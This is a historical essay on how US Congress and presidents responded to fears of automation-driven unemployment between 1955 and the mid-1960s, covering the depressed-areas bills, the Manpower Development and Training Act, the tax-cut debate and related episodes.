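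The subcommittee sat for nine days in October under Wright Patman, a Democratic congressman from Texas. One of its members was Joseph O'Mahoney, the senator who in 1940 had proposed taxing employers who used more machinery than average. *Automation and Technological Change* (1955), the report published in November by the Joint Committee on the Economic Report, lists 27 witnesses, none of them an unemployed worker. Thirteen came from companies, six from unions and three from federal agencies, and the other five were engineers, economists and management experts.

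Most of the report's 14 findings were reassuring. No witness had opposed automation. Electronics and other new industries were hiring, and some products, such as polythene and colour television tubes, could hardly be made by hand. The members expected new goods to create more jobs in related services, such as television repair. They thought automation would directly affect only a small fraction of workers, and that most people in offices, shops, finance and government would notice little. They thought Americans might choose a shorter working week, but saw no need for one to share out scarce work. They could not tell whether automation would favour large firms over small ones. They wanted the government to be a model employer when it automated its own offices, and hoped the hearings had made businessmen think about the social harm automation could cause.

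But the members qualified their optimism. They warned against counting on new industries to absorb everyone displaced from older ones, because new industries tended to be highly automated themselves. They thought automation might be more than a continuation of earlier mechanisation, and that policy should look at least three to five years ahead. Middle-aged workers could find their skills suddenly obsolete. The members also worried that automation would add to pockets of local unemployment in places such as Altoona, Pennsylvania, and South Bend, Indiana. Altoona had depended on repairing steam locomotives, and diesel engines needed far less repair. Witnesses said that automation in Detroit's car plants meant unemployment in South Bend, where a smaller carmaker had its factory.

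The inquiry examined whether there would be enough jobs, but its members came away most worried about a lack of trained people. They wrote that the "most disturbing thing" they had heard was that the country faced a shortage of scientists, technicians and skilled labour. Russia was graduating engineers nearly twice as fast as the United States and training technicians at 30 or 40 times the American rate. Both worries could be justified, since a town can be short of engineers and still have many unemployed machinists, but the shortage of engineers also affected the contest with the Soviet Union.

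They concluded that "no specific broad-gage economic legislation" was needed, because the Employment Act was already law. Their first recommendation was to keep the economy prosperous, so that people who lost work in one place could find it elsewhere. They also asked for more education, programmes for distressed areas, a better public employment service for middle-aged workers, improved statistics on productivity and occupations, and continuing study. They said employers should treat retraining as part of the cost of a new machine.

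In *Lessons From 1955*, Frazier (2025) recommends the report as a blueprint for AI policy. The report covers a great deal, but the members attached no money or deadline to any of these proposals. The Employment Act was not much of a substitute. In *MDTA*, a 1974 Labor Department history, Kremen judges that for more than a decade the act's purposes were "more symbolic than real".

### The worker who is not hired

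In the second finding, the members wrote that their appraisal "would have to be greatly revised" if it became apparent that automation was, on balance, reducing the job chances of newcomers to the labour force, which was growing by more than 750,000 people a year. Walter Buckingham, a management professor at Georgia Tech, testified, in a passage Kremen quotes, that the displaced worker "is not fired. He is the one who is not hired." Newcomers' chances of a job were therefore a sensible test.

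Suppose an insurance company has 1,000 clerks, about 100 of whom leave each year. It buys a computer and now needs only 800. If it stops replacing the people who leave, it will reach that number in about two years without dismissing anybody. The company can truthfully say that no employee lost a job to the computer, but it has also made 200 fewer hires, and the people it would have hired do not know that they missed out on a job.

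Officials could hardly have seen this in the statistics of the day. Government researchers mostly studied automation by visiting firms that had automated. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Impact of Automation* (1960) lists case studies of an electronics manufacturer, an insurance company, a bakery, an oil refinery and an airline reservation system, as well as a study of 20 offices that had installed computers. Researchers could count a firm's jobs before and after automation, but could not find the people who would have applied for the missing ones.

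National unemployment figures came from a monthly survey of households, which was too imprecise to help much. When the Census Bureau introduced a new sample in January 1954, its estimate of unemployment was about 700,000 higher than the old sample's for the same month. The difference was nearly as many people as joined the labour force in a year. If automation had kept 100,000 newcomers out of work, the unemployment rate would have risen by only about 0.15 percentage points. People who had given up looking for work were counted as unemployed only if they volunteered that they believed none was available, so the survey missed many of them. Nobody collected national figures on vacancies.

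The closest thing to a test was the unemployment rate among teenagers, which rose from about 11% in 1955 to nearly 15% in 1960. But the rate for all workers also rose, from 4.4% to 5.5%, so teenagers' position had worsened only somewhat more than everyone else's. A weak economy could have produced the same pattern. To meet the subcommittee's threshold, newcomers had to be finding it harder to get work, and automation had to be the reason. By 1960 there was good evidence that newcomers were finding it harder, but nobody could establish whether automation was the reason. Economists studying missing hires in 2026 had the same difficulty.

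The government did respond to the request for better statistics. By 1960 the Bureau of Labor Statistics had published figures on output per man-hour going back to 1909, and yearly indexes for 22 industries. These measured productivity growth, but they could not show whether a school-leaver was less likely to find a job. The subcommittee had said that its whole appraisal depended on new entrants, but the Bureau's list of publications on automation and productivity included nothing specifically about them.

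### What Mitchell and the unions said

According to Kremen, James Mitchell, Eisenhower's labor secretary, cited history as reassurance, arguing that technological change had upgraded the workforce. There were fewer unskilled workers, he said, semi-skilled workers had moved into skilled jobs, and skilled workers had become more like technicians. The mix of jobs had changed, but that does not show that the same people moved up. A firm that dismisses 50 labourers and hires 20 technicians has a more skilled workforce on average, even if none of the labourers ever works again.

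Mitchell's own department had evidence that many workers were not moving up. Its US Employment Service found that many industries preferred to train younger workers in new processes. In early 1956, despite general prosperity, people aged 45 and over made up 40% of unemployed job-seekers. Kremen reports that between 1953 and 1956 at least half of the older unemployed were out of work for six months or more, compared with a third of the younger ones. In response, Mitchell appointed a special commission on older workers.

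The joint committee took evidence on automation again in 1960. According to Kremen, witnesses from industry and government at both inquiries denied that automation would do lasting harm, though some conceded that it could disrupt employment temporarily. George Meany, president of the AFL-CIO, responded that railroad employment had dropped 10% in 1960, although the railroads were carrying as much freight as in 1957. He added that steel output had fallen 3% from its 1959 level, while employment in the industry had fallen 12%.

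Meany's steel figures imply that each worker was producing about 10% more than before, since 0.97 ÷ 0.88 is about 1.10. New machines may not have been the only cause of the changes he described. A strike closed most of the steel industry for nearly four months in 1959, which makes that year a poor basis for comparison. Railroads were losing passengers to cars and airlines, and would have needed fewer staff even without new machines. Still, Meany had shown that these industries could keep up their output without rehiring the workers they had shed.

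Many of the unions' demands, such as public works, longer unemployment benefits, lower interest rates and a tax cut, would have suited almost any kind of unemployment. To deal with automation itself, the unions mainly bargained with employers for shorter hours, earlier retirement and transfers between plants. Some companies also paid for retraining. General Electric said in 1955 that it had already spent nearly $40 million on it.

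### Senator Douglas and the depressed areas

Congress came closest to acting through a bill to help depressed areas. Paul Douglas, a Democratic senator from Illinois and a former economics professor, chaired the joint committee and had watched the coal towns in the south of his state decline. He introduced the bill on 23 July 1955, before the automation hearings began. It offered $100 million in loans to firms that would open or expand in depressed areas and another $100 million for public facilities such as roads and water mains. It also offered tax breaks, and retraining with extended unemployment benefits. A town could qualify whether it had lost its jobs to machines, to competition from oil or to mills in the South, so Congress did not have to settle the argument about automation first.

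Labour Department figures partly supported the idea of helping particular areas. Areas with a substantial labour surplus had about a quarter of the labour force but nearly a third of the unemployed, so their unemployment rate was roughly one and a half times the rate elsewhere. But about two-thirds of the unemployed lived in other areas, where the bill would not have helped them.

The administration soon offered its own bill, with a $50 million loan fund. Douglas added rural areas to his version to win southern votes, and it passed the Senate. But the House Rules Committee, which controlled what reached the floor, let the House version die. The administration's bill never came to a full vote in either house, which Kremen blames partly on the administration's lukewarm support.

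The recession of 1957–58 revived the subject. Unemployment averaged 6.8% in 1958, and Douglas gained a Republican ally, Senator Frederick Payne of Maine. Their bill passed both houses that summer with support from both parties, but the president declined to sign it on 6 September. In *Memorandum of Disapproval of the Area Redevelopment Bill*, Eisenhower (1958) objected most strongly to the size of the federal share. He thought redevelopment would work only if local people planned it and put up much of the money. His administration had proposed federal loans for up to 35% of a project's cost over 25 years, whereas the bill allowed 65% over 40 years, at what he called artificially low interest rates. The bill also allowed grants for public works even if the town contributed nothing.

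He also feared that the bill would cover towns with only temporary unemployment, and that Washington would become responsible for supporting local economies directly. He pointed out that Congress had adjourned without funding the programme, so his decision would cause no unnecessary delay, and he promised a better bill in January. His objections reflected his economic advisers' view, as Kremen describes it, that monetary policy and overall growth would do more about unemployment than programmes for particular areas or industries.

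Four days earlier, Eisenhower had signed the National Defense Education Act, which authorised about a billion dollars over four years for science teaching, student loans and related purposes. Education was also traditionally a local matter, but in October 1957 the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and shown everybody at once that it was ahead in something important. The subcommittee had raised both the shortage of engineers and the danger to towns like Altoona in 1955. Sputnik had since served as a focusing event only for the shortage of engineers, and defence was undoubtedly a federal responsibility.

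### An election, a march and a second veto

Unemployment no longer returned to its old level after each recession. It averaged 2.9% in 1953, 4.1% in 1956 and 5.5% in 1959, although output and incomes had recovered. People were also out of work for longer. The share of the unemployed who had been without a job for 27 weeks or more rose from 7% in 1947 to 11% in 1960.

Kremen describes unemployment as the chief issue in the congressional elections of November 1958, in which the Democrats gained 12 seats in the Senate and 49 in the House. The new Congress initially disappointed the unions by failing to pass an emergency extension of unemployment benefits. The election also made a compromise on depressed areas harder, because Payne, Douglas's main Republican partner, had lost his seat in Maine and the parties had moved further apart on the subject.

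In 1959 the AFL-CIO organised a march on Washington, aimed as much at the Democratic leaders as at the president. Lyndon Johnson, the Senate majority leader, proposed a joint commission on unemployment. When the House did not act on it, he set up a special Senate committee under Eugene McCarthy, a first-term Democrat from Minnesota. The committee held hearings in 12 states and, unlike Patman's subcommittee, heard from unemployed people as well as officials, educators and businessmen.

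Most of this testimony favoured retraining and aid to declining areas over a general increase in spending. It did not settle the economists' argument about causes, since a mayor whose town has lost its mill will ask for help for the town whatever the cause. But the testimony gave senators specific proposals to support. In March 1960 the committee recommended aid to depressed areas, a national training programme, a Youth Conservation Corps and reform of unemployment insurance.

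Congress passed Douglas's bill again that spring. Mitchell and Vice President Richard Nixon were among those who urged Eisenhower to sign it, but he vetoed it on 13 May. In *Veto of the Area Redevelopment Bill*, Eisenhower (1960) repeated his argument about local responsibility. He also objected that the bill would make more than twice as many communities eligible as his own proposal, leaving less for those in real need. It would lend manufacturers money for machinery, which he thought would subsidise them against their competitors. It would also include at least 600 rural counties, duplicate an existing loan programme for public facilities and create an agency whose work the Commerce Department could do.

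Eisenhower did make one significant concession by offering to accept the eligibility rules in the version the Senate had first passed, although they were broader than his own. On 24 May, according to Voteview's *86th Congress > Senate > Vote 318* (1960), senators voted 45 to 39 to override the veto, 11 votes short of the two-thirds needed. The Area Redevelopment Act became law only in May 1961, under John F. Kennedy.

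### Was the administration wrong on what it knew?

In 1955 Congress had good reasons not to pass a general law about automation. Unemployment was fairly low, even the union witnesses welcomed the machines, and nobody could have said which job losses such a law should cover. The subcommittee, chaired by a Democrat, reached the same conclusion as the Republican administration. Its main failing was that it set a test for changing its mind but did not ask for the figures needed to apply it.

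The vetoes are harder to defend. Eisenhower accepted that some towns were in serious trouble and had asked Congress for a law five years in a row, so he was not waiting for more evidence. Some of his objections to the bills were sound, though. Doubling the number of eligible towns halves what each can expect from a fixed fund, and a town that has to risk some of its own money will probably choose its projects more carefully.

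But the rule about local money was hardest on the towns that most needed help. If a new factory cost $1 million, the town, the state and private lenders would have had to find at least $650,000 under the administration's plan. In a mining town where the pit had closed, shopkeepers were losing their income too. The bill was also inexpensive by federal standards. The $200 million in Douglas's original version was about 0.3% of a year's federal spending in the mid-1950s, and borrowers would have had to repay the loans.

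The argument from overall growth was reasonable in 1955, but it had also become weaker by 1960, after two recoveries had left unemployment higher than before. Democrats on the joint committee said the administration had held back growth with tight budgets and high interest rates in order to control inflation. If they were right, the administration was relying on growth to rescue the depressed towns while its own policies restrained that growth. Growth alone would not have been enough if the structural view was right. The administration discounted the warning about particular towns by continuing to answer it with a forecast for the whole economy.

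Congress shares the blame for the delay. Douglas and his allies could have accepted the smaller programme at any time after 1955 and tried to enlarge it later. In May 1960 the two sides were close enough for a deal, but a presidential election was six months away, which probably made the Democrats less eager to make a deal.

Even if Eisenhower had signed the bill, it would have done little for the clerk whom nobody hired in a prosperous city, or for a machinist of 50 who needed a new trade. Most of its money was for attracting firms, and retraining was a minor part. Pennsylvania's retraining programme taught 28,000 people in 1958, and some officials took such efforts as proof that no federal law was needed. But most states stopped paying unemployment benefit to anyone who enrolled in a course, because they considered trainees unavailable for work. Labor Department staff had written reports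 proposing that trainees keep their benefits or receive an allowance. The administration did not act on the reports, which were still in the department's files when Kennedy's labor secretary asked for them.

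## Kennedy's turn to retraining, 1961–1963

Within 15 months of John F. Kennedy's inauguration in January 1961, the United States had one law to bring employers to declining towns and another to retrain people whose skills were no longer in demand. Kennedy was also telling reporters that keeping everyone employed while machines replaced workers was the major domestic challenge of the decade. Few of the ideas were new, but a recession and an election turned them into policy. Officials then argued about how much of the country's unemployment machines were causing.

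### From the coalfields to the White House

Kennedy spent almost a month of the 1960 campaign in West Virginia. Kremen writes that Kennedy reminded the unemployed there of the bills for depressed areas that Democrats had passed and Eisenhower had refused to sign. The state's mines employed about 125,000 people in 1948 and fewer than 50,000 in 1960. Coal output also fell by about 30% as customers switched to oil and gas. If output per miner had stayed the same, that drop would have eliminated roughly 37,000 jobs, so machines probably explain about half of the loss.

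Kennedy talked mainly about automation. In *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy at the AFL-CIO Convention* (1960), a June speech in Michigan, he described displaced miners who could not feed their children. He made seven proposals, including a national conference on automation, a nationwide job-placement service, more retraining, and a change in the law to let trainees keep their unemployment benefits. The seventh was faster economic growth, and he thought the other six could not stop unemployment from rising without it. On Labor Day he repeated the list to car workers in Flint. In the advance text, *Excerpts of an Address Delivered by Senator John F. Kennedy* (1960), he warned that automation "threatens millions of Americans with technological unemployment".

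On 30 January 1961, in the first of his *State of the Union Addresses*, Kennedy told Congress that the recession had lasted seven months and that about 5.5 million people were out of work. Senator Douglas had already reintroduced his bill to aid depressed areas. Kennedy sent Congress a version that put the programme in the Commerce Department, an arrangement Douglas had opposed when Eisenhower proposed it. Douglas accepted it, and Kennedy signed the Area Redevelopment Act on 1 May.

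The Area Redevelopment Act of 1961 authorised $394 million, nearly all of it for loans and grants to attract firms and improve public facilities. Retraining got $14.5 million a year, including allowances for trainees that lasted at most 16 weeks. Eisenhower had objected that Senator Douglas's earlier bills would spread the money over too many places, and he turned out to be right, as roughly a third of American counties eventually qualified. In June 1963 the House narrowly refused to give the programme more money, and in 1965 Congress replaced it.

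### Writing the training bill

The bill that became the Manpower Development and Training Act began in Pennsylvania, which had been retraining unemployed people since 1952. Late in 1959 William Cooper, who supervised industrial education for the state, suggested to Senator Joseph Clark that the federal government pay for similar retraining nationwide. Cooper drafted the bill in the Washington offices of the American Vocational Association, the lobby for vocational schools, and Clark introduced it in February 1961. It covered only unemployed heads of families over 30 who had at least five years' work experience, and sent the money through state vocational schools.

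Kennedy's labor secretary, Arthur Goldberg, had meanwhile asked for the retraining reports his department had written under Eisenhower. One, by the head of the Bureau of Employment Security, recommended on-the-job training for older workers and people in depressed areas. Another criticised the government for treating the retraining of experienced workers as a private matter. Goldberg's staff disagreed about Clark's bill. Some wanted to accept it with small changes, but others thought that vocational schools taught outdated skills and that a man of 50 who had disliked school would not go back to a classroom.

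The most determined critic was Michael March, an analyst at the Bureau of the Budget who had studied how the government trained war veterans. He wanted Washington to pay the full cost and the Labor Department to run the programme, using schools, firms or unions as it saw fit. When the department produced a draft much like Clark's, he sent it back. Kennedy submitted March's version to Congress on 29 May 1961.

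The Vocational Association proposed 34 amendments, and the Senate subcommittee accepted 20. These changes returned control of classroom training to the states and the federal education department, and required states to pay half the cost after two years. Senators also limited allowances mainly to experienced heads of families, capped the share of allowance money for people aged 16 to 21 at 5%, and dropped a plan to pay the moving expenses of workers who found jobs elsewhere. The Senate passed the bill in August by 60 votes to 31, with half the Republicans in favour.

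Some House Republicans feared that federal training allowances would lead to a federal takeover of unemployment insurance, which the states ran. The bill sat in the Rules Committee until its sponsors accepted a version from Charles Goodell, a New York Republican, that was close to the Senate's. The House passed it on 28 February 1962 by 354 to 62.

Kennedy kept talking about automation while the House delayed. In January 1962 he received a report on it from a 19-member committee of union leaders, employers and public figures. The summary in *Statement by the President on Receiving Report on Automation* (1962) lists faster growth first among ten recommendations, followed by help for displaced workers, public works in places likely to lose jobs, and possibly shorter hours. Two members dissented.

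On 14 February 1962, a reporter cited a Labor Department estimate that machines replaced 1.8 million workers a year. Kennedy (1962), in *The President's News Conference*, answered that the country needed 25,000 new jobs a week for ten years to employ both displaced workers and people entering the labor market. He called it "the major domestic challenge, really, of the sixties" to maintain full employment while automation was replacing men.

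The two numbers are inconsistent, because 25,000 jobs a week is 1.3 million a year, too few even for the 1.8 million displaced. The larger figure was probably an estimate of how many fewer workers employers would need to produce the same output as the year before, rather than a count of people who had lost their jobs. It is about 2.7% of the roughly 66 million Americans then at work, which is close to the yearly growth in output per worker. Such an estimate includes jobs that nobody refilled when someone retired. Neither Kennedy nor the reporter explained this, and the uncertainty did not delay the bill. Kennedy signed it on 15 March. In *Statement by the President Upon Signing the Manpower Development and Training Act* (1962), he promised up to 52 weeks of training and said hundreds of thousands of people would benefit.

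### Why both parties could accept it

Retraining appealed to liberals because it gave unemployed people a livelihood and some self-respect, and to conservatives because it moved them off benefits and into productive work. Many in both parties also believed that employers had jobs they could not fill. The act did not restrict the use of machines, and it left state schools in charge of most of the teaching. It was also cheap, with $435 million authorised over three years.

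Some conservatives also liked the structural view because, if the unemployed lacked skills, the government did not need to run a larger deficit to create jobs for them. The economist Robert Solow thought this explained much of the view's popularity, and Nat Weinberg of the United Auto Workers quoted him approvingly at hearings that Congress published as the *1965 Manpower Report of the President* (1965). Union leaders generally cared more about total spending than about retraining. The building unions worried that federal courses would undercut their apprenticeships, so the Labor Department put on-the-job training under its apprenticeship bureau to reassure them.

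Kingdon's claim that solutions wait for a political opening explains the timing fairly well. By 1960 there was a working state programme, a set of unread reports and a Senate committee's recommendation. Unemployment rose slightly higher in the recession of 1957–58 than in 1961, yet Eisenhower refused to sign the bill for depressed areas. The most important difference in 1961 was that Kennedy was president.

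The theory explains what happened next less well. Unemployment had fallen from nearly 7% in early 1961 to about 5.5% when the House voted, so the problem was becoming less urgent, yet the bill passed by almost six to one. Its sponsors had won over opponents by giving up most of what March wanted. The law also differed somewhat from the solution already in the files. The Labor Department's reports had favoured on-the-job training, but the older workers who would have benefited from it were less well organised than the lobby for vocational schools.

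### Too little spending or the wrong skills

In March 1961 William McChesney Martin, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, told a congressional committee that unemployment was largely structural and that trying to cure it with heavy spending would cause inflation. Walter Heller's Council of Economic Advisers told the same committee that the cause was inadequate demand. Kennedy called them to the White House, where, according to Time's *The Economy*, they decided that they differed only in emphasis. The disagreement did not follow party lines. Arthur Burns, Eisenhower's former chief economist, also thought most of the unemployment was due to the business cycle, though Time's *State of Business* reported that he was less keen than Heller on government stimulus.

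The Council aimed to bring unemployment down to 4%. Herren explains in *The Council of Economic Advisers' View of the Full-Employment Unemployment Rate* that the Council chose this figure using the Phillips curve, which links lower unemployment with higher inflation. The target was therefore partly a judgement about how much inflation the country would tolerate.

Heller blamed persistent unemployment on "fiscal drag". As incomes rose in a recovery, progressive taxes took in money faster than the government spent it, and the recovery stalled before everyone was back at work. His remedy was a tax cut, and a rough calculation shows why it had to be large. The Council had found that an extra 1% of national output lowered the unemployment rate by only about a third of a percentage point, because firms first lengthened hours and used their existing staff better, and because new jobs drew more people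 into the labour market. To cut unemployment from 5.5% to 4%, output had to be about 4.5% higher, or $26 billion in an economy of roughly $585 billion. If each dollar of tax cut led to two dollars of extra spending, that required a cut of $13 billion, about what Congress eventually passed.

The Council took its evidence against the structural view from a 1961 congressional staff study, mainly the work of the economist Edward Kalachek. He used the years 1948–57 to work out how unemployment in particular occupations and industries normally moved with the national rate, and then predicted each group's unemployment rate for 1960. If machines had caused the high unemployment since 1957, the most exposed groups should have had higher unemployment than predicted, but most of them had lower.

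Killingsworth (1979), in *Structural unemployment without quotation marks*, said the theory tested in Kalachek's study was a hoax, because nobody on Killingsworth's side had claimed that structural unemployment suddenly began in 1957. The objection is fair, because if machines had been pushing up unemployment among factory workers since 1948, Kalachek's baseline already included the effect and his test could not detect it.

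Killingsworth preferred to compare people by education. In 1963 he showed senators that the unemployment rate for all men was nearly the same in 1962 as in 1950, at about 6%. But for men with less than eight years of schooling it had risen from 8.4% to 9.2%, and for college graduates it had fallen from 2.2% to 1.4%. He called this a "twist" in the demand for labour, from less educated to more educated workers. He argued that a tax cut would create jobs, but that employers would run short of skilled workers long before unemployment fell to 4%. He supported the cut but compared it to a one-legged ladder, and expected it to bring the rate down only to a little under 5%.

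The Council replied that markets would deal with skill shortages as they always had, because employers who could not find trained people would train them. Both sides cited the hiring boom of the Second World War. Killingsworth pointed out that the government had paid for an enormous training programme at the time. Weinberg answered that employers had trained people because high demand made it profitable, regardless of who paid.

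Kennedy never fully chose between the two views, but he ranked the remedies. In his first report on the labour force, *Special Message to the Congress* (1963), he noted that factories employed a million fewer production workers than about six years earlier, although their output had risen nearly 20%. He still said that the "first imperative" was to stimulate demand through tax cuts, alongside better training and placement. Lyndon Johnson signed the tax cut in February 1964, three months after Kennedy's assassination. *The Kennedy-Johnson Tax Cut*, a revisionist history, gives the presidents little credit for it and concentrates on the Council's chairmen.

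Killingsworth complained that the tax cut was about 100 times as large as the training act's budget of some $130 million. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because courses do not create jobs, and at $2,000 a trainee, $13 billion would have paid for more places than the country had unemployed people. But the Council had said that training could not do much until unemployment fell to 4%. Good courses take years to set up, so this was a reason to start building them early, yet the Council was content with very little training.

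### What the fall in unemployment settled

A year after the tax cut, the two sides took their figures to the U.S. Congress and drew opposite conclusions.

| Measure | Early 1964 | Early 1965 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 5.4% | 4.8% |
| Teenage unemployment rate | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| Black unemployment as a percentage of the white rate | 205% | 210% |
| Labourers employed outside farming | 3.18 million | 3.46 million |
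| Areas with substantial and persistent unemployment | 560 | 470 |

Otto Eckstein, a member of the Council, stressed that unskilled workers and teenagers had gained jobs faster than most people. Killingsworth replied that the Council had promised unemployment would fall most sharply among teenagers, Black workers and the less skilled, and had been wrong. Their claims are compatible. Teenagers' employment had risen by almost 4%, but so many more of them were looking for work that their unemployment rate hardly moved.

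Killingsworth's own forecast that unemployment would stay near 5% soon proved wrong. The rate fell to 4.1% by the end of 1965 and 3.3% early in 1969. Many leading economists took this as proof that he had been wrong all along. In his 1979 article he replied that the tax cut had caused only a small part of the fall. He estimated that the Vietnam War had lowered the rate by 0.9 percentage points by 1969, because young men were in the army or had enrolled in college. Another 0.5 points came from a 1965 decision to count people in certain government work and training programmes as employed, together with the growth of those programmes, and 0.2 came from a change of definitions in 1967. By his figures, these factors accounted for 1.6 points of the 2.1-point fall, and unemployment would have been about 4.9% without them.

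This estimate fits poorly with the dates, because most of the fall had happened by December 1965, when the army's expansion had barely begun. War orders are also a form of spending. Killingsworth reported that about half of the new blue-collar jobs between 1965 and 1968 were in defence industries, which suggests that employers would hire factory workers if somebody bought enough of what they made. But he also found that employment among less-educated men declined even during this boom. Inflation rose too, from under 2% in 1965 to more than 5% in 1969, much as Martin had feared.

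The fall in unemployment during the 1960s disproved the claim that several million of the unemployed had become unemployable, but it did not show that a tax cut alone could have brought the rate so low. Even after a year of rapid growth, the Labor Department still listed 470 depressed areas, and the national rate could not show whether a miner who had lost his job in 1955 ever found another as good.

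### What the training act did

The programme started slowly. About 34,000 people enrolled in its first fiscal year, and 58,000 completed their courses in 1964, equal to 1.5% of the unemployed by Killingsworth's calculation. Enrolment reached roughly 265,000 in 1967. By the time Congress replaced the act in 1973, about 2 million people had taken part.

The trainees were not always the people who most needed help. Officials were supposed to train people for jobs those people could reasonably expect to get, so they tended to turn away applicants with poor prospects. Weinberg told Congress that the act's placement record was good under the circumstances, but that while jobs were scarce, a trainee might take a job that would have gone to another unemployed person. He also accused Chrysler of making the government pay for training the company would otherwise have done itself.

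It was also hard to measure how much trainees benefited. Suppose a man usually earns $4,000 a year, makes only $2,500 in the year he loses his job, takes a course and then earns $4,100. His earnings are $1,600 higher than in the year before the course, but most of that is recovery from a bad year, and the course may have added only $100. The economist Orley Ashenfelter identified this problem when he compared the Social Security earnings records of people who began courses in 1964 with those of other workers. In results published in 1978, he estimated that men gained $150 to $500 a year soon after training, and perhaps half as much five years later. Women gained $300 to $600, and their gains lasted. These gains were worthwhile at 1960s wages, but a $300 raise would not restore the income of a miner or steelworker who had lost a well-paid union job.

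The programme also moved away from displaced workers. As experienced men went back to work, the people still unemployed were more often young, Black or poorly educated, and the large generation born after the war was starting to leave school. In December 1963 Congress raised the share of allowances that could go to young people from 5% to 25% and allowed courses in basic reading and arithmetic. In 1966 the Labor Department decided to reserve about 65% of places for disadvantaged people. These groups needed the help, and the change was a sensible response to a different labour market. But the act, which Congress had passed because of automation, now had little connection to it, and no other federal programme took on workers such as a displaced machinist of 50. Trade Adjustment Assistance, also created in 1962, covered only people hurt by imports.

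### The railroad firemen

The training act was for people who had already lost their jobs, while the railroad unions were trying to prevent job losses. Firemen had shovelled coal on steam locomotives, and a 1937 agreement kept them on diesels, which used no coal. In 1959 the railroads announced that they wanted to remove firemen from freight and yard engines, where about 40,000 of them worked. The unions said that a second lookout in the cab prevented accidents. In February 1962 a presidential commission sided largely with the companies and recommended gradually reducing the number of firemen, with compensation.

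Kennedy wanted unions and employers to settle such disputes themselves. In May 1962 he told the Auto Workers that his administration had and sought "no powers of compulsion". But the railroad unions rejected the commission's plan, the Supreme Court allowed the railroads to go ahead, and by July 1963 the country faced a national rail strike. Kennedy asked Congress to let the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railroads, impose interim rules. Congress instead set up a special arbitration board on 28 August, in the first peacetime federal law to compel arbitration of a labour dispute.

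That November the board ruled that the railroads could eliminate about 90% of firemen's jobs in freight and yard service. Firemen with at least ten years' service could stay until they retired or left. Those with two to ten years could keep working unless the company offered them a comparable job, and those with less than two could be dismissed with severance pay. Much of the loss therefore fell on young men who would otherwise have become firemen.

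Congress acted on Kennedy's request in five weeks, but the depressed coal towns had waited nearly six years for a much weaker law. A firemen's strike would have stopped freight across the country on a known date, so Congress did not need better evidence of displacement before acting. The firemen got their protection because they could threaten to strike, as unemployed miners could not, and because the companies could afford to wait for the firemen to retire.

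### Sweden

In Sweden, unions and the state had made helping workers change jobs a permanent part of economic policy. A national labour market board with union and employer members had existed since 1948. In 1951 Gösta Rehn and Rudolf Meidner, two economists at the main union confederation, proposed a plan that gave it a larger role. Unions would demand the same pay for the same work, whether or not the employer was profitable. A weak textile mill that could not afford the rate would shrink or close, while an efficient engineering firm would pay less than it could afford and have money left to expand. The board would then retrain the textile workers and help them move to the engineering firm. The government would restrain total spending to prevent inflation.

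Weinberg told the U.S. Congress that Swedish employers were expected to give two to six months' notice of large layoffs, so that officials could start finding new jobs before the old ones ended. The state also paid much of workers' moving costs, a form of aid that American senators had struck from the training bill. According to Killingsworth, Sweden aimed to retrain about half of its unemployed every year. Since Swedish unemployment was under 2%, that was less than 1% of the workforce, but still around ten times the American effort in 1964.

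Sweden's low unemployment also made the policy easier to run, because trainees usually had jobs to go to. Garth Mangum, an American official who favoured training, told Congress that such programmes had their most impressive successes in countries short of labour. The United States therefore could not have expected the same results from the same spending in 1962. Not all Swedish workers welcomed the help. People joked that the board's initials, AMS, stood for *alla måste söderut* ("everyone must go south"), because many of the declining districts were in the north and the new jobs were in the south.

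## The US automation commission and the fading of the issue, 1964–1973

In March 1964 the American economy had been growing for three years and Congress had just passed a large tax cut, but unemployment was still 5.4%. That month President Lyndon Johnson asked for a national commission on automation. Johnson (1964) wrote in *Letter to the President of the Senate* that technological progress should not impose too great a hardship on individual workers. The commission reported in February 1966. Its members concluded that machines had not caused the high unemployment, but that the government owed much more help to the people machines displaced. By then unemployment was about 4%, and few people in Washington were still worried about automation.

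### The Triple Revolution memorandum

Thirteen days after Johnson's letter, 35 mostly left-wing intellectuals, activists and technologists sent him a far more alarming document. The group called itself the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), after upheavals in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", its word for computers combined with self-regulating machines. The signers included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economists Gunnar Myrdal and Robert Heilbroner.

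They pointed out that productivity had grown by more than 3.5% a year for three years and told Johnson to expect even faster growth, according to a history of the debate in The American Interest. They thought machines could soon produce enough for everybody, so the main economic problem would be distributing the output. Akst, in *Automation Anxiety*, quotes their claim that "the traditional link between jobs and incomes is being broken". They wanted the government to guarantee every family an adequate income as a right, whether or not anyone in it worked. Life (1964) called them "far-out thinkers", and a White House lawyer sent a reply.

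The memorandum cannot have prompted the commission, because Senator Jacob Javits, a New York Republican, had already introduced a bill for one in July 1963, and Democrats had followed with their own versions. The signers' forecast was weak because it assumed that a few years of fast productivity growth would continue indefinitely. Productivity usually rises quickly in a recovery, when firms get more work out of the staff they already have. American productivity growth slowed sharply after 1973.

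### Study or delay

On 6 July 1964 Senator Joseph Clark, who had sponsored the first federal retraining bill, held a hearing on the proposed commission. The hearing record, the Senate Subcommittee on Employment and Manpower's *Nation's Manpower Revolution* (1964), gives some reason to think a commission was a way to postpone decisions. Clark's subcommittee had already heard 26 witnesses on these bills and published a long report on unemployment with many recommendations. He asked Luther Hodges, the commerce secretary, what a commission could add. Hodges answered that it would coordinate what others had proposed.

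The Council of Economic Advisers also supported the commission. Its acting chairman, Gardner Ackley, wrote in a letter that a body including officials and members of Congress would suit a problem that people already understood, but that in this case the country needed private experts "to explore and define the nature of the problem". Yet the Council had been telling Congress since 1961 that it knew why unemployment was high.

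Clark warned that more study was "no substitute for action", and said he did not want anyone to tell him the next year to wait for the commission. Willard Wirtz, the labor secretary, promised the administration would not wait. He said 250,000 to 300,000 young people a year were landing on a "human slag heap" because machines had taken the unskilled jobs they would once have found. As evidence of action, he cited the tax cut, changes to the training act, the Civil Rights Act and an anti-poverty bill, which Congress passed the following month.

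Wirtz largely kept his promise. In 1965 Congress passed big education laws and new aid for Appalachia without waiting for the commission. In June 1965, before the commission had finished its work, its members unanimously urged congressional leaders to raise unemployment benefits and pay them for longer. But while the commission sat, Congress created no major programme for experienced workers who had lost their jobs, and for them the inquiry may well have meant delay.

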